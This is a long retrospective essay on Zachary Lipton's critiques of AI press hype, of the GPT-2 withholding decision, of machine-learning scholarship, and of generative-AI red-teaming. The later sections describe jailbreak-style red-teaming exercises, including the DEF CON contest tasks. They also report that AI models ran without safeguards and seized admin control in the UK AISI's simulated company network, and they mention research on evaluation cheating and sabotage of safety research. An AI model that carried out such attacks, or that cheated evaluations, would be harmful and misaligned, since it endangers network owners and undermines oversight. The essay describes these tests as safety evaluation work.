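# Zachary Lipton's critiques of AI hype and doom, 2017–2024, in hindsight

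## Press coverage of AI: "The AI Misinformation Epidemic" (2017) and the GPT-2 announcement (2019)

Zachary Lipton is an associate professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and the chief technology officer and chief scientist of Abridge, which sells AI software for drafting clinical notes. His Carnegie Mellon faculty profile, *Zachary Lipton*, lists a doctorate from the University of California San Diego, an open textbook with millions of readers and a blog called Approximately Correct. Between 2017 and 2024 he published criticisms of how people talk about and test AI, beginning with press coverage.

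Machine learning means building software that learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. To build a program that recognises cats, a programmer shows it many labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, its parameters, until most of its guesses match the labels. Deep learning does this with neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple calculations. A language model is a machine learning system that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. It usually does so by estimating the probability of each word given the words before it, and multiplying:

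P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A model that can estimate those factors can also generate text by choosing a likely first word, then a likely second word given the first, and so on.

### The 2017 post

Lipton was still a doctoral student when he published *The AI Misinformation Epidemic* on Approximately Correct in March 2017. He wrote that breakthroughs in computer vision and speech recognition had given machine learning real power over industry and society, and that much of the attention was "warranted". But he worried that interest had spread far beyond the people who had a concrete understanding of what was happening. In his view, few academics had the talent or inclination to write for the public, few journalists had the technical grounding, and charlatans were filling the gap. He had seen the incentive to cover deep learning while blogging for KDnuggets,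 a data science site, where articles on the subject drew roughly ten times the readers of other stories.

His evidence came mostly from his own experience. He said that widely shared lists of "AI influencers", some from companies like IBM, consisted largely of people with no discernible contribution to the field. Educated people who learned what he did kept asking him about the Singularity, a predicted point, popularised by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, at which machine intelligence improves itself beyond human understanding. Lipton called the idea "quasi-religious" and said it had no reliable definition. He also thought that newspapers, with some exceptions, had not improved with practice. He singled out a Vanity Fair article on Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind. In the comments he complained that it attributed progress in AI to the two men's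 personalities and did not separate science from prophecy.

One reader noted that "The AI Misinformation Epidemic" offered no quantitative analysis. Another said that lawyers, doctors and economists have always found reporting on their own fields just as poor. A third thought Lipton was exaggerating the problem. Lipton replied that bad coverage far outweighed good, and compared the situation to the financial press's failure to explain derivatives before the 2008 crash. He offered no count, so his claim remains an informed impression. He named some reporters he admired, including Jack Clark, who had recently left Bloomberg for OpenAI.

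When asked what harm the misinformation did, Lipton said that people worried about sentient machines and overlooked problems that were already visible. He listed discrimination by algorithms that make decisions about people, technological unemployment, and recommender systems, which choose what each user sees online and optimise only for clicks. He gave Facebook's trouble with fake news as an example. He argued that voters who could not understand these things could hardly be expected to regulate them. He was less concerned about harm to researchers, because hype brought them high salaries in the short run.

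Lipton promised four more posts, covering the influencer industry, the "prophets" of futurism, the failures of the press, and the dangers of misinformation. That spring, as part of the press instalment, he published a critique of a Guardian documentary about an android called Erica. The other three posts do not seem to have appeared under the headings he announced.

The phrase spread more widely than the series. InfoQ's *The AI Misinformation Epidemic* (2017) covered the post within weeks, alongside an investor's remark that machine learning or blockchain could multiply a company's valuation by up to five. In 2018 the Guardian ran an essay by Oscar Schwartz on the same theme, which Memex's *The unhinged discourse around AI* excerpted. Schwartz's main example was a Facebook experiment from the previous summer in which two chatbots learned to haggle over items such as hats and books. Their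 training did not reward grammatical English, so they drifted into a repetitive shorthand, and news outlets then ran headlines claiming that Facebook had shut down machines that had invented a secret language. Lipton told Schwartz he had watched "interesting-ish research" turn into "sensationalized crap". The Facebook experiment is a better example than any in Lipton's own post, because readers can compare the paper with the headlines and see where the story went wrong. That September he made his argument at a conference, warning that opportunists with overblown claims were overshadowing the technology's real promise, as MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is often overhyped* (2018) reported.

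### Which Singularity?

The weakest part of the 2017 post is its treatment of futurism, and readers noticed at once. One defended Kurzweil by saying that technological capability grows at a double exponential rate. Lipton asked what exactly was growing, since technology "is not a quantity". The reader replied with a formula, W = W₀ · exp(C₁ · exp(C₂ · t)), in which W could stand for the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum buys. That answers Lipton's question but doesn't explain how cheaper calculation would lead to intelligence. Another commenter thought it wouldn't, because even an infinitely fast processor "would scarcely help" when nobody knew what to run on it.

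Another objection came from a reader with no attachment to Kurzweil, who complained that critics of the Singularity lumped Kurzweil's forecasts together with the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, and then mocked the combination. Kurzweil extrapolates from historical trends in technology. Yudkowsky argues that a system good enough at designing AI could improve its own design, that the improved system would be even better at designing AI, and that its goals would not be good for humans unless somebody had worked out how to make them so. Rejecting Kurzweil's forecasts does not answer this argument, because it does not depend on them.

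The comments contain no identifiable reply from Lipton to this objection. His question about what was "doubly exponential" is a fair answer to Kurzweil but has no bearing on Yudkowsky. When another reader called general AI, meaning AI able to do most things people can, an existential threat at an unknown distance, Lipton disputed only the reader's low estimate of how much misinformation there was. The post on futurism was the natural place to distinguish Kurzweil's views from Yudkowsky's. Without that distinction, the charge of "quasi-religious" thinking fits Kurzweil but applies only weakly to Yudkowsky. The post also doesn't state Lipton's own view of catastrophic risk.

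### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, it had 1.5 billion parameters and was a scaled-up version of an earlier model, GPT. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, but it could also write coherent paragraphs, answer questions about a passage and do rudimentary translation. OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, citing concerns about "malicious applications".

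The Guardian told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse, and Wired described GPT-2 as a text generator too dangerous to make public. Lipton posted a response within days. He pointed out that ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and BERT, from Google, had already shown that a large network trained on raw text could be adapted to many language tasks. GPT-2 applied what were by then standard tools to a bigger dataset. He called the results "interesting but not surprising" and said he would expect a similar step "in a month or two" from any of tens of equally strong laboratories. He concluded that withholding the model achieved nothing, because OpenAI did not have anything the other laboratories lacked.

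Lipton wrote that fabricated text posed real risks to society, and that he had thought so since 2015, when he trained a network to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. He also allowed that OpenAI's staff might have been sincerely alarmed by what their model produced. But he complained that the company had a habit of using its blog to push immature work into the news by playing up safety. As a past example, he gave the New York Times coverage OpenAI had won for the "unsurprising" finding that a system trained on the wrong objective learns to behave in ways its designers dislike. This example is weaker than he intended, because although the finding may not have surprised specialists, the difficulty of specifying the right objective is close to the core of the argument his 2017 critic had asked him to take seriously.

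Other researchers shared Lipton's suspicions about the publicity. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* quoted the researcher Matt Gardner, who complained that journalists had received early access under embargo while no researchers he knew of had seen the large model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that academics in the field had reacted largely negatively, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had held it back to generate media hype. Jack Clark, by then OpenAI's policy director, defended OpenAI on Twitter. Two years earlier, Lipton had praised him as one of the few lucid reporters on AI.

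The most useful challenge came from a reader named Kaj, who pointed out that OpenAI had already explained why it was withholding the model. The company had acknowledged that others could reproduce the work, but it wanted to limit how many groups could do so at first and give researchers time to discuss publication norms like those in biotechnology and computer security. Lipton replied that trying to address a question was different from answering it convincingly. He said that the media blitz was unwarranted, that withholding this particular model still achieved nothing, and that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to open a serious discussion. But Kaj had shown that OpenAI was betting on the value of a short delay, whereas Lipton's post had assumed it was relying on being special.

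### How long the delay lasted

The first comparable model, Grover, appeared at the end of May 2019, about three and a half months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI introduced it in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. Its largest version had the same architecture and number of parameters as GPT-2, 1.5 billion, but the team trained it on news articles and built it partly to detect machine-written news. They were also cautious, and at first gave that version only to researchers who applied for it. A closer copy, OpenGPT-2, followed on 22 August, six months after the announcement. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, adapted Grover's code, collected a dataset like OpenAI's and released the model to everyone. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. OpenAI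 published the full GPT-2 on 5 November, almost nine months after announcing it.

The estimate of "a month or two" was too short, by a factor of about two if Grover counts and three if only a true copy of GPT-2 does. Lipton was, if anything, too cautious about who could do it. He had spoken of tens of strong laboratories, but two people managed it with borrowed code and cloud credits.

It is harder to tell whether the delay achieved anything. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that people found the text convincing, that outsiders could adapt the model for misuse, and that its own detector caught about 95% of the output. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Lipton could argue that there had been little to prevent, while OpenAI could credit its caution. Lipton's explanation seems more likely, because a version half the size had been public since August without obvious trouble.

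The effect on debate is easier to see. In a retrospective, CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, called publication norms the AI governance discussion that drew the most attention in 2019 and credited OpenAI's decision with starting it. This is evidence against the claim that the decision achieved nothing, but weaker evidence against Lipton's complaint about how OpenAI handled it. The digital rights group EFF left open whether withholding was right, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without detailed analysis while refusing academics access.

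GPT-2 has since become the standard comparison whenever a company holds a model back. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. That same month surprisetalk (2026) re-posted Slate's 2019 article on GPT-2 to a discussion site under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*. One commenter wanted a compilation of all such "classic OpenAI moments", and added that they used and loved OpenAI's coding tool.

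Lipton's 2019 test, whether the developer has something others lack, separates the two cases fairly well. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Seven months is not much longer than OpenAI's lead over the Brown graduates, but companies that learn of flaws in their software can use that time to repair them before attackers have the same tools. OpenAI's lead in 2019 offered no comparable way to make the public less willing to believe fluent text.

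### What "science as usual" missed

Lipton was right that GPT-2 was an existing method on a larger scale. The part of his judgement that has aged worst is that he treated this as a reason for the public not to care. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as the model grows. With enough data, ten times the parameters cut the error by roughly 16%, and the pattern held across several orders of magnitude. If that continued, a laboratory could improve its models by making them larger, without waiting for a new idea. OpenAI did so that year with GPT-3, which kept GPT-2's basic design but had more than a hundred times as many parameters, and could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, after further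 training on human feedback.

More computing power helped a great deal once researchers had a method that could use it, although the commenter had said in 2017 that an infinitely fast processor would scarcely help.

Lipton's own post contained clues that GPT-2 was important. He noted that it often beat earlier systems on tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for. He also noted how long its text stayed coherent, which had surprised him a few months earlier in piano pieces from a similar Google model. But he judged the work as a reviewer would, by how much it differed from earlier work, and by that measure it was modest. A reader who directed a health communication centre at Northwestern University suggested that specialists might have lost sight of how remarkable these systems had become in five years. Lipton agreed that the public should know the state of the art and objected only to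 informing them through a splashy press release. In hindsight, the editors who ran the story were right to cover GPT-2, though fear of a robot apocalypse was a poor reason to do so.

Larger language models have also drawn much more attention to unemployment, one of the harms Lipton considered neglected. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of the young had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. But *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reported that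 youth hiring in Canada had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI. Lipton was right to want the subject discussed in 2017, though it is still too early to say how large the harm is. His 2019 post looks a little awkward now, because the technology under suspicion descends from GPT-2, which he thought newspapers should have left alone.

In June 2026 Lipton was himself the subject of careless coverage when Digg, a news aggregator, reported that he had left Google DeepMind. Digg's source was apparently Lipton's parody of a post by the Nobel laureate John Jumper. On 19 June Jumper had announced on X that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years, as Singh (2026) reported in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, and Lipton posted something in much the same words. Lipton's career history contradicts Digg's report. The Org's *Zachary Lipton*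 lists him at Carnegie Mellon since January 2018, with earlier jobs at Amazon and Microsoft and none at DeepMind, and Abridge (2023) announced in February of that year that he was joining the company.

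## Research standards: "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" (2018)

In 2017 Lipton had blamed journalists for much of the confusion about AI, and a year later he criticized researchers. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, who was then at Stanford, described four habits they thought were spreading through machine learning papers: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify what caused an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and misusing language. They wrote the paper for Machine Learning Debates, a workshop at ICML, one of the field's main conferences, and said it was not a balanced assessment of the field. They took their examples mostly from established researchers, who could respond, and from their own work.

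### Batch normalisation

The first example was a technique that almost everyone used. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015 to make neural networks train faster. During training, a network processes examples in small batches. For each number x that a layer produces, batch normalisation subtracts the batch's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and applies a scale γ and a shift β that the network learns:

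y = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

Ioffe and Szegedy said that batch normalisation worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in a layer's inputs when training updates the parameters of earlier layers. This explanation is plausible, since steadier inputs should make learning easier, but Lipton and Steinhardt pointed out that Ioffe and Szegedy never said how to measure the shift, so nobody could check whether batch normalisation reduced it. Other researchers repeated the explanation, and one paper from the same year called the problem "well-known".

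Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) had tested the explanation two months before Lipton and Steinhardt's paper, in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained three versions of a standard image-recognition network on small labelled photographs. The first had no batch normalisation, the second had it, and the third had it followed by random noise whose mean and variance changed at every step, which made the inputs to each layer unstable again. If batch normalisation helped by steadying the inputs, the third network should have lost the benefit. It trained almost as well as the second and much better than the first, even though its inputs were less stable than those of the first. Adding the same amount of noise to the network without batch normalisation stopped it from training at all.

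Santurkar and colleagues also supplied the definition of internal covariate shift that the 2015 paper lacked. They measured how much each layer's gradient changed when the earlier layers were updated. The gradient determines the direction and size of the adjustments that training makes to a layer's parameters. By this measure, networks with batch normalisation had as much internal covariate shift as those without it, and sometimes more.

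They argued that batch normalisation makes the error change more smoothly as the parameters change, so training can safely take larger steps. They supported this with measurements and a proof that holds under certain conditions. Their negative result is more convincing, because the noise removed the supposed cause but left the benefit almost intact. Lipton's textbook, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), accepts that the original explanation seems to be invalid, but adds that it deserves no more criticism than "thousands of similarly vague claims made every year". That is fair to Ioffe, whom Lipton and Steinhardt thanked for comments on their draft.

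Steinhardt admitted to the same fault in the ACM Queue version of the paper, where he and Lipton say which of them made each mistake. He had written that data with many dimensions gives an attacker more room to fool a system, but had not run any experiment to check this.

### Tuning, theorems and names

Papers often introduce several changes at once and report that the combination beats the previous best. An ablation study removes one component at a time to see which one causes the improvement. Suppose a new model has two extra modules and better training settings, and scores 90 where the old model scored 85. If it still scores 90 without either module but drops to 85 with the old settings, the new settings caused the improvement. A reader who sees only the final score will probably credit the modules.

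Something similar had happened with language models, where researchers had attributed a series of improvements to new architectures. In 2018 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom re-examined these improvements, tuning the hyperparameters (the settings a researcher chooses before training) equally well for each competing model. The LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997, performed best. This was a fairer comparison rather than an ablation, but it also tested whether the new architectures had caused the gains. Lipton and Steinhardt cautioned that ablations were neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that some required too much computing power to be practical.

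They called the third habit "mathiness", a word they borrowed from the economist Paul Romer for mathematics that impresses or obscures rather than clarifies. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague had told him that a paper of his needed more equations because reviewers liked them. The main example in "Troubling Trends" was Adam, a popular algorithm for adjusting a neural network's parameters. The paper that introduced Adam included a theorem about convex problems, in which the error surface is shaped like a single bowl and every downhill path leads to the bottom. Neural networks have much more irregular error surfaces, so the theorem had little bearing on the algorithm's main use. Its proof also turned out to be wrong. Steinhardt again offered an example from one of his own earlier papers, which discussed "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little to do with the paper's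 algorithm.

The fourth habit was giving tasks and techniques names that suggest more than the evidence supports. "Reading comprehension", for instance, had come to mean accurate predictions on particular datasets. When Danqi Chen, Jason Bolton and Christopher Manning examined one such dataset, based on news articles, they found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions, so a program could score well without comprehending much. Only 2% required several sentences, and the rest were ambiguous or contained errors. Lipton admitted naming one of his own techniques "fear".

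Lipton and Steinhardt also objected to "suitcase words", Marvin Minsky's term for words that carry several meanings. One of their examples was an equation in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that treats "intelligence" and "optimization power" as if each were a single quantity. Lipton had made the same objection to Kurzweil's admirers, and in 2024 he complained about undefined terms in safety testing.

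### Causes, remedies and objections

Lipton and Steinhardt called their account of the causes speculative. Machine learning had grown rapidly since about 2012, so each reviewer had more papers to read and a smaller share of reviewers were experienced. They suggested that new reviewers were easier to impress with theorems and novel architectures, that overworked experienced reviewers relied on checklists, and that researchers excused weak arguments when results were strong. The press and investors also rewarded exciting claims, and Lipton had seen investors drawn to start-ups because their research had been in the news. The paper showed that the four habits existed, but it did not count how often they occurred in any year and so did not establish that they were becoming more common.

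"Troubling Trends" advised authors to ask what worked and why, and to report ablations, error analyses, and checks on whether a result held up in different settings. Before including an explanation, authors should ask whether they would rely on it to make a prediction or get a system working. Reviewers should ask whether they would have accepted the paper if the authors had done a worse job. For example, they should rate a paper with one simple idea and two failed experiments above one that gets the same improvement by combining three ideas without testing each separately. Lipton and Steinhardt also wanted more surveys that stripped out exaggerated claims and more room at conferences for critical papers, though they admitted their own interest in the latter.

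The obvious objection was that the field was already doing very well. Lipton and Steinhardt discussed a strong example, the 2012 image recognition paper that helped start the deep learning boom. It combined several techniques without ablations, and some later proved unnecessary, but the results were so important that waiting for more experiments might not have been worthwhile. Early readers also worried that high standards would suppress unusual ideas or delay papers for years, as happens in economics. Others might say that the people who invent methods don't also have to explain them.

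Lipton and Steinhardt replied that many of the bad habits resulted from success rather than causing it, and that much of the success had come from careful experiments on how to train networks. Most of what they wanted would take a few extra days. If their standards would keep someone from sharing an idea, they preferred that the person ignore the standards and share it. This makes the advice easy to accept but leaves open how much speed they would have given up for better papers.

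### Reproducibility and ablations

Papers have become easier to check. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. The team also estimated how many papers were reproducible, meaning that other researchers could follow the documentation and reach the same conclusions. An earlier study had reproduced 86% of papers with open code and data, and 33% of those with open data only. In 2024 about 27% of papers fell into the second group, which gives:

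0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

The same calculation gives 28% for 2014, but these estimates are rough because the earlier study covered only 7 papers of the first kind and 15 of the second. The increase in sharing is much better established, and it began before conferences introduced the first reproducibility checklist in 2019. The share of papers with open code was growing by about four percentage points a year before then and by nearly six a year afterwards. Checklists may have done more to improve the reporting of routine details such as the hardware used, where the annual increase went from half a point to more than seven.

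Not every field has kept up. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) looked at 168 papers on algorithms inspired by natural selection and found that only 62 came with code, data or other material for reproducing the work.

Lipton and Steinhardt had, however, praised the field's progress on reproducibility in 2018, and it was never their paper's main complaint. Anyone could have run the batch normalisation code, seen the same improvement and still believed the wrong explanation. Evidence on ablations would be more relevant, but there is less of it. *AblationBench* (2025), which tests whether AI can plan ablations, draws on about 89,100 reviews of submissions to ICLR, another major conference, from 2023 to 2025. Its creators selected reviews that asked for missing ablations. So reviewers do now ask for ablations, as Lipton and Steinhardt wanted, and authors still leave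 them out, but the dataset does not show whether they do so less often than in 2018.

### Authors who cannot explain their papers

The pressure on reviewers has become far worse. ICLR received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to *Explaining the New Policies* from STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. STOC fears a similar increase. Its committee says AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even for people who do not understand the problems or why anyone cares about them.

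For its 2027 edition, STOC therefore limited each author to five submissions and required authors to put their names on their papers, post them publicly and record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantive use. A human author must give the talk, and under STOC's *Author Video Instructions* reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC's public list contains 1,665, so submissions roughly doubled despite the limit.

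Lipton and Steinhardt assumed that authors understood their own work and sometimes presented it badly. A small trial in August 2026 suggests that this assumption is no longer safe. Nihar Shah, a professor at Carnegie Mellon and an editor-in-chief of the machine learning journal TMLR, picked ten papers and invited their authors to discuss them before he rejected the papers without review. Seven interviews took place. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that for three papers, the authors could not answer basic questions, such as what problem they were studying or what their symbols meant. Shah had chosen papers that already looked weak, so the trial is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

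TMLR is nevertheless acting on it. From January 2027, some authors will have to go through an automated interview before their papers reach reviewers, according to TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026). The journal has also given clear writing more weight in its acceptance criteria, a change that the 2018 paper might have recommended. The computer vision conference CVPR has addressed the shortage of experienced reviewers more directly. For 2027, an author may submit at most one paper on which no author has the publication record to serve as a reviewer.

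AI can also help raise standards. ICLR (2026) offered authors a Google tool that criticises drafts before submission. When ICML tried the tool, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Of those with experimental results, 31% said it had prompted them to run new experiments, which is what Lipton and Steinhardt most often wanted from a paper. These figures come only from authors who chose to respond, and Google staff helped write the announcement. Since July 2026 TMLR has gone further, giving every submission one AI-written review that assesses only whether the work is sound.

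### Did bad explanations slow progress?

Lipton and Steinhardt were right that influential papers gave poor explanations of their results. They also made the more ambitious claim that flawed scholarship could "stymie future research" and that clearer papers would speed it up. Evidence of bad explanations does not establish this. Batch normalisation kept speeding up training while researchers misunderstood why it worked, and Adam remained useful after its proof was found to be wrong. AI capabilities have improved very quickly since 2018. They might have improved faster with better papers, but Lipton and Steinhardt offered no way to estimate the difference.

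The best support for Lipton and Steinhardt's view comes from the scaling laws of 2020, which helped persuade laboratories to build larger language models. Kaplan and colleagues found these laws through the kind of patient measurement that the 2018 paper recommended. This is a good reason to think that careful experiments help progress, but weaker evidence that careless papers hold it back, since laboratories can ignore a paper's bad explanation and still use its method.

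In 2021 Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI performance on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best systems then scored about 7%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt admitted to having underestimated progress too. Steinhardt's own registered forecasts for the following year were more accurate. The best MATH score reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's predicted range, and the result on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, fell at the 66th. Steinhardt had also published the reasoning behind the forecasts in advance, and later found that it left out the extra data on which newer models would train. The 2018 paper had proposed a similar test of an explanation, which was whether its author would use it to make predictions.

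Steinhardt criticized loose scholarship but still took AI risk seriously. In June 2023, in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt predicted that by 2030 AI would outcompete most professional mathematicians at research that computers can check, and urged people to start preparing for large effects. That November, in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, Steinhardt (2023) described four ways such a system could cause a catastrophe, through misuse, goals its developers had not intended, or both.

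## Safety testing: "Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" (2024)

In 2018 Lipton objected to words that carry several meanings at once. Six years later he helped write a paper about one such term, "red teaming", which had entered government policy. Red teaming means having people or programs probe an AI system for harmful or unwanted behaviour. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer, Anusha Sinha, Wesley H. Deng, Lipton and Hoda Heidari, all at Carnegie Mellon, asked what companies and researchers did under that name and whether regulators could rely on it.

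### From war games to chatbots

In the 1960s, the US military used the term "red team" for the side that played the Soviet Union in exercises, while a "blue team" played the United States. Computer security specialists later borrowed the term for a team that, as CSET explains, tries to break into a building or network as a real attacker would. AI developers took the term from computer security, but testing a chatbot may not involve a break-in. Often the tester just types requests to try to get the model to produce something it is supposed to refuse, such as hate speech.

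In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. One challenge was to get a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem, and another was to make it reveal a fake credit card number. CSET thought the contest was good public education, but warned that a legal requirement to red-team would be "wide open for interpretation" without a shared definition.

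A language model can produce almost any text, so its developer can't list in advance every way it might go wrong. Asking people to look for problems is a sensible response, which helps explain why red teaming spread. In a 2023 survey by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, 98% of respondents agreed that leading laboratories should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times and told federal agencies to develop guidelines for it.

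The order defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues complained that this definition left out which flaws to look for, who should look, what resources they should have and what should happen to the findings. They asked whether red teaming was a basis for policy or just "vibes". Lipton had made a similar point to the Senate in 2023, calling it "more a 'vibe' than a concrete practice".

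### Six exercises and 104 papers

The team searched for reports and news stories and chose six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the DEF CON contest. They also collected 104 research papers, mainly by searching academic databases for terms such as "red-teaming" and "jailbreak" (a way around a model's restrictions), and sorted them by type of risk and general method. According to the longer preprint, two authors worked separately through detailed notes on the exercises and papers to identify the main themes. As a further check, the team reviewed public comments on red teaming sent to NIST, the US standards agency, and held a workshop with experts.

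Six exercises found this way are not a representative sample, as the paper acknowledges, and companies do testing they never disclose. The findings are therefore better evidence about what the public could learn from red teaming than about how well companies did it.

The exercises had very different purposes. One was meant specifically to find risks to national security, but most had a broad aim, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Developers hoped a broad aim would lead testers to try many different things, but it didn't always.

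The red-teaming exercises also differed in what they tested. Most testers could only send requests to the model and read its replies, while some experts received versions without safety restrictions. This matters when interpreting a result, because tests without the restrictions show what the system can do, while tests with them show how well they hold.

The testers were hand-picked experts, crowds of paid workers or conference visitors, or other language models. Members of a crowd typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release. Feffer and colleagues also pointed out that incentives may keep a company's own staff from ever recommending that it block a release, and that outsiders who might recommend this usually have no power to enforce it.

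Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful output, and none came with a complete account of its cost. Every exercise found problems, but none led a company to withhold its model. A company may be able to fix a problem before release, so the more serious finding is that outsiders often couldn't tell whether anyone had. In every case, though, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

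Anthropic's exercise for Claude 1 shows how these choices interact. It was meant to find harms ranging from offensive language to the disclosure of personal information. The testers were crowdworkers with limited time, who could only exchange messages with the model. Some of them kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harms that took longer to elicit may have gone untested. Anthropic was unusually open about the results and published all 38,961 attacks, along with the workers' hourly pay. But the number of attacks is a much better measure of how often people tried than of how many different risks they covered.

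### A disputed distinction

The research papers were just as varied. People tested by hand in 20 of them and with help from AI in 42, while the other 42 used automated searches or targeted a particular part of the system. Feffer and colleagues also separated "dissentive" risks, such as hate speech, where people disagree about what counts as harmful or how dangerous it is, from "consentive" risks, such as leaking private information, where they agree. They counted 69 papers on dissentive risks alone, 19 on consentive risks alone, 14 on both and 2 on neither, and concluded that researchers were putting too much effort into behaviour that might be acceptable in some contexts.

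This is the least convincing part of the paper. In a 2024 blog post headed *Research paper*, a reader at the Digital Harbor Foundation agreed with most of the paper but found this distinction confusing, because the supposedly clear-cut examples also depend on context. A phishing email, for instance, may be a crime or part of staff training. The count is also weak because agreement about a risk doesn't measure its size. People may disagree about whether a chatbot should explain how explosives work and still have good reason to test it.

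### The question bank

The paper's practical proposal is a list of questions to answer before, during and after a red-teaming exercise. One planning question is "What is the threshold of acceptable risk for finding this vulnerability?" Without an answer, a company can find a problem and decide afterwards that it was tolerable. Another is whether the testers' resources "realistically mirror those of the adversary", since an hour of a crowdworker's time is little evidence of what an attacker with months to spare could do. A question for after the exercise is who is in charge of implementing the fixes. Feffer and colleagues presented the list as a starting point rather than finished guidelines.

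Their conclusion is milder than the title. They wrote that red teaming "may be a valuable big-tent idea" and that companies may use it effectively behind closed doors. They objected to presenting it, on the basis of public definitions, as "a panacea for every possible risk". They said this verges on security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They called existing tests "necessary but perhaps insufficient" and wanted more guidance and requirements from above, and they did not say that the risks were imaginary. In comments to NIST, even companies with red-teaming experience asked for concrete guidance, which supports their call for more of it.

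That guidance has been slow to arrive. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In July 2026 an international network of AI testing bodies was still working out best practice at a meeting in Seoul, and in October the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the technical practices it thought developers most urgently needed. The term "red-teaming" is still broad. AISI files posts under "Red Team" on subjects as different as stress tests of companies' internal monitors, cheating in evaluations, and whether models would sabotage safety research.

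### The UK's test of GPT-6 Astra

Individual tests have become much more precise, though. On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of a hacking test, Zero Energy, on three OpenAI models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the test was meant to find out whether a model can discover and exploit a way into a well-designed company network when nobody has deliberately left one. The network simulated that of a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI told each model to gain administrative control of the research systems, but not how to do it.

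AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, put GPT-6.2 Astra's record at 12 out of 12 runs. The five hours in that headline is flattering, since the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

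Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI also described the test's limits at length. The models ran without their usual safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an attack, one standard Windows defence was off, and the software lacked recent updates. AISI also disclosed that a configuration error had given the models a better starting position than intended. On the other hand, a larger budget or a human guiding the model might have produced stronger results.

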